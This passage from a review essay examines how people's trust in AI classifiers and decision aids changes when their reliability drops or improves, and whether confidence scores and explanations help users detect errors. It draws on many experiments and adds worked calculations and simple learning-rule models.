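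The model described the 240 participants best overall, but it wasn't the best fit for every individual. Among those whose estimates clearly favoured one model, 7% to 47%, depending on the condition, were best described by a model in which people learn nothing. This was especially common when reliability fell only from 90% to 70%. Some of these people may have noticed the change and not bothered to move the slider. But an ideal observer would have needed about twenty trials to detect the drop, half the length of the low-reliability block. So feedback after every decision evidently doesn't guarantee that everyone will react to a moderate decline.

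### Seeing a decline that isn't there

People can also report that a system is getting worse when it isn't. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed the output of a simulated system that found objects in images. Some participants only marked whether its answers were right, and others also corrected the boxes it drew around objects. Its accuracy never changed, but participants in every group thought it became less accurate over time. Those who corrected the boxes gave it the lowest ratings, perhaps because fixing an error by hand makes it more memorable. Whether they believed the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference.

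When Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the design with a system that classified texts by topic, participants thought the system became more accurate, although its accuracy again had not changed. The researchers attribute the different result to the task, since people can reasonably disagree about which words best identify a topic but not about whether an object is inside a box. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the material also differed in other ways.

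Given these results, a fall in perceived accuracy during a bad block doesn't prove that people noticed the classifier getting worse, because some of that fall might have happened anyway. Peters and Scharlau had no group with constant accuracy to measure this drift, although a steady drift wouldn't explain why trust seems to have partly recovered by the fourth rating. Hutchinson and colleagues' first experiment had such a group, so it gives stronger evidence on whether people noticed.

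People may also notice an error without reporting it. Trust and reliance don't directly show whether someone has noticed an error, so *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) looked for signs of unreported doubts in visual attention. Participants saw two abstract shapes, each with a label, and judged the order of two visual events at most a tenth of a second apart. From these judgments, the researchers estimated how much attention participants had available and how they divided it between the shapes.

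People had less attention available when both labels were wrong than when both were right, so the errors affected them. But a wrong label didn't draw more attention to its shape than a right one did. Peters and colleagues also found no sign that the change in attention helped people judge the labels afterwards.

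## Does trust return, and does the order of good and bad blocks matter?

Peters and Scharlau's participants seem to have regained most of the trust they lost during the bad blocks, but they had already seen the system perform well. People whose first experience of a system is poor have no such memory. Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations by giving some people an aid that got steadily worse and others an aid that got steadily better.

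### An aid that improves

In the first of their two experiments, 98 people, mostly from a Canadian university's participant pool, did the blue-or-orange task that Holland and colleagues later reused. The aid showed its recommendation for 1.5 seconds, then the picture appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant gave a single answer. Over six blocks of fifty trials, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for 45 people and rose from 50% to 100% for the other 53. Participants knew the aid's accuracy might vary from block to block but got no feedback on their own answers or the aid's. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 every ten trials.

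When the aid got worse, trust rose slightly during the perfect first block and then fell, with some delay. When the aid got better, trust also fell, at a roughly constant rate from block to block, and it didn't rise even in the last block, when the aid was always right. People's accuracy followed the aid's in both groups, so those with the improving aid became more accurate even as their trust in it fell.

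Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that an aid no better than chance may have led people to disregard its advice for the rest of the session. Accuracy rose, so they can't have disregarded it completely, but they could still have relied on it much less. For example, someone might be right 70% of the time alone and unable to tell right advice from wrong. If she follows an aid that is right 50% of the time on half of the trials where they disagree, she scores 60%. If she follows a perfect aid on only a fifth of the trials where they disagree, she scores 76%, even though she follows it less than half as often.

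For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 49 new people and started the aid at 70% reliability. Reliability rose by ten points per block to 100% and stayed there for the last three blocks. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust follows an improving aid only if the aid starts out reasonably good. They recommend a starting reliability of about 70%, which is close to the threshold that Wickens and Dixon proposed for an aid to be useful.

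That conclusion comes from comparing the new participants with the group that started at 50% in the first experiment, and people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. In the first block, the new participants trusted their 70% aid less than the other group trusted its 50% aid. A better aid shouldn't get less trust, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People who start with low ratings also have more room to raise them. The recommendation is still sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the contrast between rising and falling trust suggests.

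The 70% group's accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% throughout, even in the last three blocks, when their trust had risen and they could have scored 100% by copying the aid. Trust and performance therefore diverged in both experiments, but in opposite ways.

### Switching without a change in trust

Rittenberg and colleagues collected only one answer per trial, so they couldn't tell whether people had followed the aid or had reached the same answer themselves. Holland and colleagues repeated the first experiment's schedule but asked for one answer before the recommendation appeared and a final answer after it. They recruited 139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed data from 80 of them, 40 in each group.

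Trust stayed flat in both groups. The switch rate rose by about two percentage points per block when the aid was improving and fell by about three when it was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own (*p* = .15 and .05), but the difference between the groups across blocks was (*p* < .001). Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on a system can change independently of their trust in it.

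Another possible explanation is that the switch rate changed only because the mix of right and wrong advice changed. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone and, like the average participant in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, accepts 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice after a disagreement. If the aid is always right, she is wrong whenever they disagree, and she switches 34% of the time. If the aid is right 50% of the time, its advice is wrong in 70% of disagreements, and she switches in 24% of them. That is a fall of ten points over five steps, or two points per block, which is most of the change Holland and colleagues found. Their participants may have used the advice in the same way throughout, which would fit the flat trust ratings fairly well.

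Why trust fell in one study and stayed flat in the other is harder to explain. Holland and colleagues suspect that giving a first answer explains the difference. But if giving a first answer also made disagreements easier to notice, trust should have changed more in this experiment than in the earlier one.

Differences between the samples may also explain why the results differed. Holland and colleagues dropped everyone whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, because they suspected these people weren't paying attention. Someone guessing on 300 trials would reach that score only about one time in a hundred, so nearly everyone who remained could see some difference between the pictures. Rittenberg and colleagues gave people 25 practice trials without the aid but report no exclusions for poor accuracy. They dropped incomplete data and people who chose the same colour on more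 than 95% of trials, so they may have kept some people who could barely do the task. Those people would have learned almost nothing about the aid from the pictures, and their ratings could have drifted down out of boredom or disappointment whether the aid was becoming more or less reliable. The studies also recruited participants from different places and paid them differently, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

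### Self-confidence

In both of Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the aid's reliability affected trust more when people were more confident in their own ability. These results suggest that confident people use their own answers to check the aid. This would be in addition to taking less notice of it, which the traditional view predicts. The earlier calculations about disagreement also support this explanation, if confident people are more accurate.

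However, confidence isn't the same as skill. Holland and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 throughout, but had no way to tell whether it was justified. Rittenberg and colleagues also measured confidence without manipulating it, and people who use more of one rating scale may simply use more of the other.

Knowledge of the subject probably matters for similar reasons. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, note that it can affect both people's trust in a system and their confidence in detecting its errors. Detection matters as much for recovery as for decline. Pareek et al. (2024) point out that better accuracy can restore trust only if users can detect it, and even then often does not restore it fully. Detection is difficult even in simple tasks. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability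 Changes*, a 2024 virtual-reality study, people's observations of changes in a robot's reliability differed from those expected from the underlying probabilities.

### A learning rule with unequal gains and losses

A simple rule shows how fast trust should return. Let *T* be a person's trust in the system on a scale from 0 to 1. After a right answer, *T* rises by *a*(1 − *T*), and after a wrong one it falls by *bT*. With illustrative values of *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.15 and *T* = 0.60, a right answer raises trust to 0.62 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.51.

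If the system is right with probability *r*, the average change per trial is

*ra*(1 − *T*) − (1 − *r*)*bT*.

Trust settles where this equals zero, at

*T* = *ra* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*].

The settling point is therefore 0.045/0.060 = 0.75 at 90% reliability and 0.030/0.090 = 0.33 at 60%. On average, each trial closes *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* of the remaining distance to that point, or 9% in a bad block and 6% in a good one. Trust covers half the distance in about 7 trials after reliability drops and about 11 after it recovers. Recovery is slower because more of the trials in a good block are successes, which move trust at the lower rate.

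By this rule, thirty trials at 60% accuracy would lower a person's trust from 0.75 to 0.36, and thirty more at 90% would bring it back to 0.69, recovering 85% of the loss. But trust would average only 0.58 over the second thirty trials, so the recovery would look little more than half complete in a study that reported block averages.

Setting *b* larger than *a* reflects the finding that failures lower trust faster than successes restore it, for which Rittenberg and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2021) and Sanchez. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with their quality monitor. But the rule can produce this pattern even if the two rates are equal. With *a* = *b* = 0.1 and trust at 0.8, an error lowers trust by 0.08 and a success raises it by only 0.02, because a trusting person already expects successes and their trust has little room to rise. To show that people give errors more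 weight, researchers would have to compare the two effects when trust is near the middle of the scale, or estimate both rates from the whole series of ratings.

The same two rates are unlikely to suit everyone. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) groups people by how their trust changes and tries to identify those who may not update their beliefs as probability theory prescribes (the Bayesian pattern). Its model predicts a person's type with 70% accuracy, though that is useful only if it beats always guessing the most common type. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also argues that models of repeated interaction should allow for differences between people.

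### Why trust can fall while a system improves

The rule does not predict what happened with Rittenberg and colleagues' improving aid. Under the rule, trust can fall at first if people expect more than a 50% aid can offer, but it should then rise as reliability does. The aid made no errors in the last block, so every trial there should have raised trust, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. Yet trust did not rise in that block among the people who had started with the 50% aid.

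The rule's most obvious flaw is that it assumes people see whether each answer is right. Learning models of automation reliability usually assume this too. In the models of Strickland et al. (2024), for example, people learn by observing whether each automated decision was correct. But Rittenberg and colleagues' participants could only compare the aid's answer with their own impression of the picture. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone would agree with the aid on 50% of trials in the first block, when it was useless, and 60% in the last, when it was perfect, so she would see only a slight sign of the improvement.

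The table shows what happens if agreement replaces correctness in the rule and people also learn much more slowly, with *a* = 0.002 and *b* = 0.006. Trust starts at 0.70 in both versions.

| Aid's reliability in the block | Trust at the end of the block, original rule | Trust at the end of the block, slow learning from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
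| 80% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.43 |

With these changes, trust falls in every block even when the system is improving, because the person expected more agreement than she got and is still adjusting when the session ends. If the blocks run in the opposite order, her trust falls from 0.70 to 0.41, so the modified rule also reproduces the decline in both groups.

This explanation still doesn't account for two of the results. Trust rose slightly when the aid was perfect in the first block, and it rose over several blocks when the aid started at 70%. We could add that people stop updating their trust once they have given up on a system. But if low trust made them stop, the 70% group should have stopped first, because it trusted the aid less in the first block. Something else would have to make them stop, such as the experience of useless advice. It seems at least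 as likely that the two groups differed from the start.

Trust may also have declined in both directions for reasons unrelated to reliability. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants thought an object detector was getting worse even though its accuracy was constant. Rittenberg and colleagues had no group with constant reliability, so we can't tell how much trust would have fallen anyway over 300 repetitive trials.

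### Early errors and late errors

Other experiments keep the number of errors the same and change only when they occur. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people each review 14 labelled images as either a military operator or a social-media moderator. After each image, participants said whether they agreed with the classifier's label and then saw the correct one. The classifier made either no errors or one, which came on the first image, the last, or somewhere in between. Every error labelled something harmless as dangerous, and a separate group of 117 people had judged beforehand which errors were severe. Each participant experienced one of 16 conditions, which combined two contexts, two levels of severity and four timings (counting no error as one).

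Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type of error | First image | Random point | Last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A minor error made almost no difference to trust, whenever it came. A severe error on the last image lowered trust by 0.68 compared with no error. Participants' comments help explain why one mistake in 14 could matter so much. One wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

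Freel and colleagues conclude that late severe errors do the most damage. The averages fit that conclusion, but the difference between a severe error on the last image and one on the first is only 0.26, and it isn't among the significant comparisons they list. If the groups were of equal size, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The two "no error" averages differ by 0.14, although neither group saw an error.

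The claim that timing matters more when the stakes are high is weaker still. All the significant comparisons came from the military scenario, but the direct test found no significant difference in the pattern between the two scenarios (*p* = .58).

Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Trust Recovery Journey*. Their 208 participants each judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving algorithmic advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues conclude that late errors damage trust less because people have had time to build it up.

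The two experiments had conflicting results partly because they measured trust at different points. Kahr and colleagues followed it through the session, so they could see both the fall and the recovery. Freel and colleagues measured it once, when people with an early error had seen 13 correct labels after the error and people with a late error had seen none. The original learning rule predicts different levels of trust for these two groups. If trust starts at 0.60, it ends at 0.75 when the error comes before the 13 correct labels and at 0.68 when the error comes after them.

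But Kahr and colleagues found that a late error caused a smaller immediate drop in trust than an early one. The same rule predicts a bigger drop, because there is more trust to lose by then. Their result fits better with a person who keeps count. Suppose her trust is the share of right answers so far, and she starts as if she had already seen two right answers and one wrong one. An error on the third case lowers her trust from 80% to 67%, while an error on the eleventh lowers it only from 92% to 86%. After 14 cases with one error, however, her trust is 88% wherever the error came, so counting can't produce the order effect that Freel and colleagues report. People may do some of both, like the person in the modelling that followed Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, who has a slow and a fast estimate. The slow estimate would become harder to shift with experience, while the fast one would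 still react to the latest error.

### First impressions

Neither rule predicts that a first impression will last. Under the counting rule, an early error matters exactly as much as a later one, and under the original rule its effect fades with every trial. Yet several studies that followed people for longer report lasting effects of a bad or good start. In *Second chance for a first impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) gave people accurate or inaccurate advice over several sessions and found that trust developed slowly and that first impressions had a strong influence. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, includes a delivery-planning study in which the AI's performance changed over four sessions in two weeks. From all its studies, the thesis concludes that certain first experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead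 to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance, and that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors. One of those studies appears to be the legal-case experiment by Kahr and colleagues, so the thesis isn't wholly independent support for their findings.

A bad start can also slow recovery within a single session. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to twenty trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Everyone saw the error at the same point, so the experiment doesn't show whether a later error would have damaged trust less.

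When people rate a system just after it has made a mistake, that mistake seems to influence the rating more than the system's earlier performance does. First impressions matter more for how people use a system afterwards, though the evidence for this comes from very different tasks. When a classifier gets worse after a long good run, each new error temporarily lowers trust, but the good record makes people more willing to excuse it. Excusing an isolated error is reasonable, but the error may instead be the start of a bad block. Experiments with a single error can't distinguish these cases, because the system always goes back to being right.

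### Do people with well-calibrated trust perform better?

In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether people whose trust matched an aid's reliability did better at their task. The aid's reliability either rose from 80% to 95% or fell from 95% to 80%, in steps of five percentage points. How well people's trust matched the aid's reliability had little relationship with how well they performed or detected failures. The researchers didn't report separate trust scores for the rising and falling orders, so their results don't show whether trust followed a decline more closely than an improvement.

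The range of reliability may explain much of this. A person who is right 70% of the time alone, and who can't spot the aid's errors, should follow the aid at all four levels, so noticing the changes wouldn't help her. She would score 87.5% on average by always following it. If she instead matched her reliance to its reliability, following it on 80% of disagreements when it was right 80% of the time and so on up to 95%, she would score 85.6%. Calibrating reliance helps more when the aid's reliability crosses the person's own accuracy, as it would for her in a fall from 90% to 60%.

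## Do confidence scores and explanations help when accuracy is low?

A confidence score or explanation helps people judge individual labels only if it differs between right and wrong labels, and it must still differ after accuracy falls. For example, three classifiers might each get 60 of 100 labels right. The first reports 90% confidence in every label. The second reports low confidence in 32 of its 40 wrong labels and 12 of its 60 right ones. The third was more accurate until it began receiving some pictures unlike its training data. It reports high confidence in most of its new mistakes, so it reports low confidence in only 14 of its 40 wrong labels, and in 12 of its 60 right ones.

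The table shows how accurate a person would be if she accepted every high-confidence label and used her own answer for the rest. Her accuracy when working alone is assumed to be 70% in both groups of pictures.

| Classifier | High-confidence labels that are right | Low-confidence labels that are right | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally confident about everything | 60 of 100 | None shown | 60% |
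| Doubtful about most of its errors | 48 of 56 | 12 of 44 | 79% |
| Confident about most of its new errors | 48 of 74 | 12 of 26 | 66% |

She would do better to ignore the third classifier's labels, but she may have good reason to keep using them. When the classifier was right 90% of the time, it could have shown low confidence on 8 of its 10 errors and 18 of its 90 correct labels in every 100. Then 97% of its high-confidence labels would have been right. It would also have shown low confidence on 26 labels in 100, the same number as now, so she could not tell from the display that its accuracy had dropped.

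Conventional classifiers assume that every picture belongs to a category they were trained on, so they can be highly confident about things they have never seen (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, 2025). A classifier trained only on cats and dogs might confidently label a squirrel as a cat.

A confidence score or explanation can raise people's trust, make them accept more advice whether it is right or wrong, or help them tell right advice from wrong. Only the last is clearly a benefit when accuracy is low. In Ingram's study, for example, trust in the blocks with 60% accuracy was slightly higher when confidence scores were combined with heat maps, whether the label was right or wrong.

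### Showing more of an aid's reasoning

Gegoff and colleagues tested whether seeing more of the Recommender's reasoning helped people use its advice. The two vehicles in each mission differed in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change these figures. The Recommender proposed the vehicle it rated better as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Sometimes it missed a hazard or miscalculated its effect, and some of these mistakes led it to propose the wrong vehicle as Plan A.

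About half of the 193 participants saw only bar charts of the Recommender's final scores. The rest also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each one raised or lowered the score, which made mistakes visible. For example, if the map showed a storm on a vehicle's route but no storm symbol appeared above that vehicle's bars, the Recommender had left the storm out. People who saw only the final scores had to work out the storm's effect themselves to find the mistake.

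Participants also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit when someone correctly chose Plan A and judged the information correctly. With the simpler display, people using the 65% reliable Recommender had a much lower hit rate than people using the 90% reliable one (*d* = 1.06). With the detailed display, the hit rates did not differ significantly. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the extra detail removed the under-reliance that comes with low reliability.

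Under-reliance may not explain all of the missing hits, though, because a participant who accepted a correct plan but wrongly called its information inaccurate didn't score a hit. Gegoff and colleagues had told the low-reliability groups that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable", which could have made them doubt accurate information even when they followed the advice. The result was the same in an analysis of the 90 missions that were identical at both levels of reliability, so harder missions can't explain it.

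The extra detail didn't reduce over-reliance on the more reliable Recommender. At 90% reliability, people rejected 65% of wrong plans with the detailed display and 67% with the simpler one. With the detailed display, they rejected more (76%) when the Recommender was 65% reliable. However, the evidence that high reliability causes over-reliance is fairly weak, because the effect of reliability on rejections across both displays wasn't significant (*p* = .11). The 90% Recommender also made mistakes in at most 12 of 120 missions, so each person had few wrong plans to reject.

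Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the highly reliable Recommender didn't examine the details closely enough, but without eye-tracking they couldn't tell whether people had ignored the details or misunderstood them. Checking less closely would be a reasonable way to save effort. If each check takes five seconds, finding a mistake takes about 14 seconds on average at 65% reliability and 50 seconds at 90%. People who expect mistakes will look at the details anyway, and clearer details help them confirm that a plan is sound, but people who expect the advice to be right may never look. This is one argument for prompts triggered by a user's trust.

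The amount of detail people saw had no significant effect on their trust, which averaged 3.1 out of 5 with the 90% Recommender and 2.3 with the 65% one. But with more detail, people made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds instead of 18 and rated their workload slightly lower.

Reliability differed between groups, so no participant saw the Recommender become less reliable. Someone who did would be used to accepting its advice without much checking and would remember being told it was highly reliable. The detailed display might eventually help her, but only once she started using it.

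### Explanations that help only at 60% reliability

In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), 54 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI. Each participant did blocks of twenty trials with the AI at 60%, 75% and 90% accuracy. One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second also saw charts for the two features that had most influenced the prediction, such as a chart of the share of people at each level of education who earned more than $50,000. A third saw the prediction, the charts and a confidence score.

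Confidence scores and explanations both increased agreement with the AI when it was 60% reliable, but not when it was 75% or 90% reliable. At 60%, people accepted more correct predictions, while the number of wrong predictions they accepted didn't change significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that transparency can increase appropriate reliance without increasing over-reliance when reliability is low. They also acknowledge that transparency didn't help people detect errors.

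The evidence on wrong advice is limited because each block at 60% accuracy contained only eight wrong predictions. If the charts had made people accept wrong predictions ten percentage points more often, each person would have made less than one extra error per block on average. An increase this small could easily go unnoticed among 54 people split between three displays. Each person saw twelve right predictions in the same block, so a change in how people treated right advice was somewhat easier to detect.

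The charts may have helped people with the task itself rather than with understanding the AI. Someone who doesn't know how income varies with education can learn it from the chart and make a better prediction without the AI's advice. This could also explain why the charts didn't help people detect the AI's errors. The AI would probably make many of its mistakes on unusual people, such as a highly educated person with a low income, and in those cases the chart would point towards the same wrong answer.

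Adding confidence scores to the charts had no detectable benefit. The two groups with charts accepted almost the same number of right predictions in the 60% block (*p* = .92). The group with confidence scores took longer to reject wrong predictions than the group with no extra information, but didn't reject more of them. The scores came from the income model, but Wang and colleagues chose which predictions to show so that the AI reached the intended reliability. They don't report how well the scores distinguished right predictions from wrong ones among those shown.

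The AI's reliability changed for each participant but, as in Ingram's follow-up, the results combine people who started with the 60% block and people who reached it after a more reliable one. The results therefore don't show how explanations affect people's response to a drop in reliability.

In the first experiment of *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), 208 students decided whether a school should close because of snow. Each student used forecasts that led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. They completed ten trials with supporting weather data and ten without. The data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast turned out to be wrong, so students couldn't use the data to spot errors.

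Before they learned the outcome, students rated their trust in individual forecasts about 0.4 points higher on a six-point scale when they saw the data. They didn't follow the forecasts more often, and their overall trust at the end of each block was no higher. Their decisions were less accurate with the data, but the data may not have misled them, because the blocks contained different forecasts. In the 90% group, the one misleading forecast without data predicted exactly six inches, the threshold for closing the school, and four inches fell. A student who hesitated to close at the threshold would have been right by luck. With data, the misleading forecast predicted four inches and six fell, so students had less reason to hesitate to keep the school open.

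In Short's second experiment, 163 participants saw forecasts with errors that they could detect using the weather data. Across her two experiments, she reports only trends suggesting that transparency helps most when reliability is lower. These trends fit the findings of Gegoff and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, but add little support on their own.

### Confidence displays from better and worse classifiers

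The effect of a confidence display can depend on the classifier. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes an experiment in which 135 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each participant got advice from one of three versions of the same image network, which were less accurate than the average person, about as accurate, or more accurate. For each picture, participants answered alone, saw the advice, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct category.

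About half of the participants saw only the classifier's most likely category. The others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence. The shaded display reduced the odds of a correct final answer by 23% for people using the worst classifier and increased them by 14% for people using the best. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, accuracy would fall to 64% with the worst classifier or rise to 73% with the best. The shaded display had no significant effect on accuracy with the middle classifier.

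It also raised the odds that people abandoned their first answers by 56% with the worst classifier and 41% with the middle one, but lowered them by 30% with the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people with the best classifier could ignore its advice when its confidence was low and their own was high, and that the worst classifier's scores misled people.

The worst classifier had been trained on clear photographs but not distorted ones, whereas the researchers had trained the other two on distorted pictures as well. It therefore resembles a good classifier whose pictures have become unexpectedly noisy. Such a classifier could lose accuracy and produce misleading confidence scores at the same time. Testing a display only while the classifier works well isn't enough, because the display can be helpful before such a change and harmful afterwards.

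The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of confidence, though. The confidence display also showed alternatives to the classifier's first choice, and some of the extra switching when the classifier was poor may have been to these alternatives. The regressions, as described, accounted for how distorted each picture was but not for differences between people. With only 20 to 24 people in each group, a few unusually skilled participants could have influenced the results.

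### Calibration and usefulness

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think the worst classifier's display did harm because its scores were poorly calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of its labels right when it reports 80% confidence. To measure how far a classifier departs from this, researchers sort its labels into groups by confidence and calculate

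calibration error = sum of (share of labels in the group × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|).

The first classifier in the opening example reports 90% confidence in every label and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration error is 30 percentage points. If it reported 60% confidence in every label, its calibration error would be zero. The scores still wouldn't help anyone decide which labels to accept, because right and wrong labels would have the same score. But a person who is right 70% of the time could infer from the 60% score that she should generally prefer her own answers.

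The second classifier might show 90% for high-confidence labels and 50% for low-confidence ones. Those labels are right 86% and 27% of the time, respectively, which gives a calibration error of about 12 points. That error is larger than if the classifier reported 60% for every label, but the scores are much more useful for judging individual labels. Low calibration error is therefore not enough to make a display helpful. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of calibration and accuracy, because the least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated.

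A drop in accuracy can also change what a score means, even if the scores still separate right labels from wrong ones equally well. Suppose a classifier reports low confidence for 80% of its wrong labels and 20% of its right ones, both before and after its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Its low-confidence labels are right 69% of the time before the drop and 27% afterwards. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone would do about equally well before the drop whether or not she followed those labels, but afterwards she would do much better using her own answers.

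### What people do with a perfect warning

Harris and colleagues gave people a confidence display that marked every error. Their 130 participants checked pages of 15 pictures that a simulated classifier had labelled as cats or dogs. On each page, the ten correctly labelled pictures had green borders to show high confidence, and the five wrongly labelled ones had yellow borders. Participants had 18 seconds to correct each page.

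One group saw the classifier make mistakes on cats and dogs, which participants knew it had been trained to recognise, while the other saw it make mistakes on squirrels and other small mammals outside its training. The second group felt they understood the classifier better, rating their understanding 3.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 in the first group. Participants' written answers suggest this was because the second group could see that it recognised only cats and dogs, while the first had to guess why its confidence was low. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought the classifier performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

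But the group with errors on unfamiliar animals corrected slightly fewer mistakes, 4.25 out of 5 per page compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that these people may have become complacent because the borders were so dependable. That explanation doesn't fit the task well, because anyone who relied completely on the borders would have found every mistake. Each yellow border in this group marked an animal that was neither a cat nor a dog, so participants only had to choose "other" to correct it. Some may have run out of time, and Harris and colleagues also say the difference could be due to chance.

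Many participants didn't rely completely on the borders. Some noticed that yellow always meant an error but still checked the green pictures. This was unnecessary on these pages, but participants couldn't be sure the pattern would continue, and the habit could protect them if the classifier later made errors with high confidence. In every group, the classifier was right two-thirds of the time and its pictures had confidence borders, so the experiment doesn't show how much the borders helped or how people would respond if the borders became inaccurate.

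An inaccurate classifier that nearly always reports high confidence seems to make the task especially difficult. Harris and colleagues report that in earlier work with similar image classifiers, people performed worst and trusted the classifier least when it had low accuracy and high confidence. So people may realise such a classifier is untrustworthy and still struggle to find its errors.

### Confidence that changes during use

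McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested continually updated confidence with pilots in a flight simulator, who used a decision aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw how confident it was as conditions changed. Pilots who saw the updated confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is evidence of better decisions as well as better-calibrated trust. However, the pilots could also see how the aircraft responded, whereas someone judging a blurred picture usually has no comparable evidence that their first decision was wrong.

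In 2013, Desai and colleagues followed up their earlier work on driving a robot whose reliability dropped during a run. They measured trust while people were driving and showed some of them how confident the robot was. Seeing the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. However, switching control is a less informative measure of how well people tell correct outputs from mistakes than accepting or rejecting labels, because taking over can be sensible even when the robot would have made no mistake.

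*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when confidence scores stop being informative. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned whether it was. The questions had fictional premises, so participants had to rely on the scores rather than their own knowledge.

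In the ordinary trials, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence scores ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. The scores weren't strictly calibrated, because an answer with a score of 60% was always right, but a person who knew the ranges could use them to tell right answers from wrong ones about 91% of the time. People who saw only ordinary trials learned to do about as well, reaching 89% in the first experiment and 92% in the second.

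Other participants saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with confidence scores of 70% to 100%, then 45 more ordinary answers. They bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the group that saw only ordinary answers. In the second experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of these confident errors. The table shows how people did afterwards.

| Confident errors | Earnings from question 19 onwards | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
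|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

Late in the session, people who had seen five confident errors could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as accurately as people who had seen none, but their trust was still lower, as measured by their bets, which were 1.5 cents smaller. If the size of a bet was unrelated to whether the judgment was correct, the smaller bets account for about four-fifths of the difference in the two groups' expected earnings at that stage.

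Smaller bets were reasonable at first, because by the end of the five errors, answers with scores between 70% and 85% had been right only about half the time. But another 25 ordinary answers would have raised that share to nearly 80%, so people's bets should have increased if they were keeping count. They may have feared another run of confident errors. Nobody told them that the bad run was over, and their caution would have protected them if it had continued.

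The experiment also tested misleading confidence separately from low accuracy. Another group saw five right answers with scores of only 10% to 40%, so their system was more accurate during that run than in ordinary trials. Afterwards they still earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for people who saw only ordinary answers and 4.0 for people who saw five confident errors. A run of misleading scores can evidently do lasting harm even when accuracy rises, though confident errors lowered people's bets more than underconfident right answers did.

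### Can a good explanation make up for a bad classifier?

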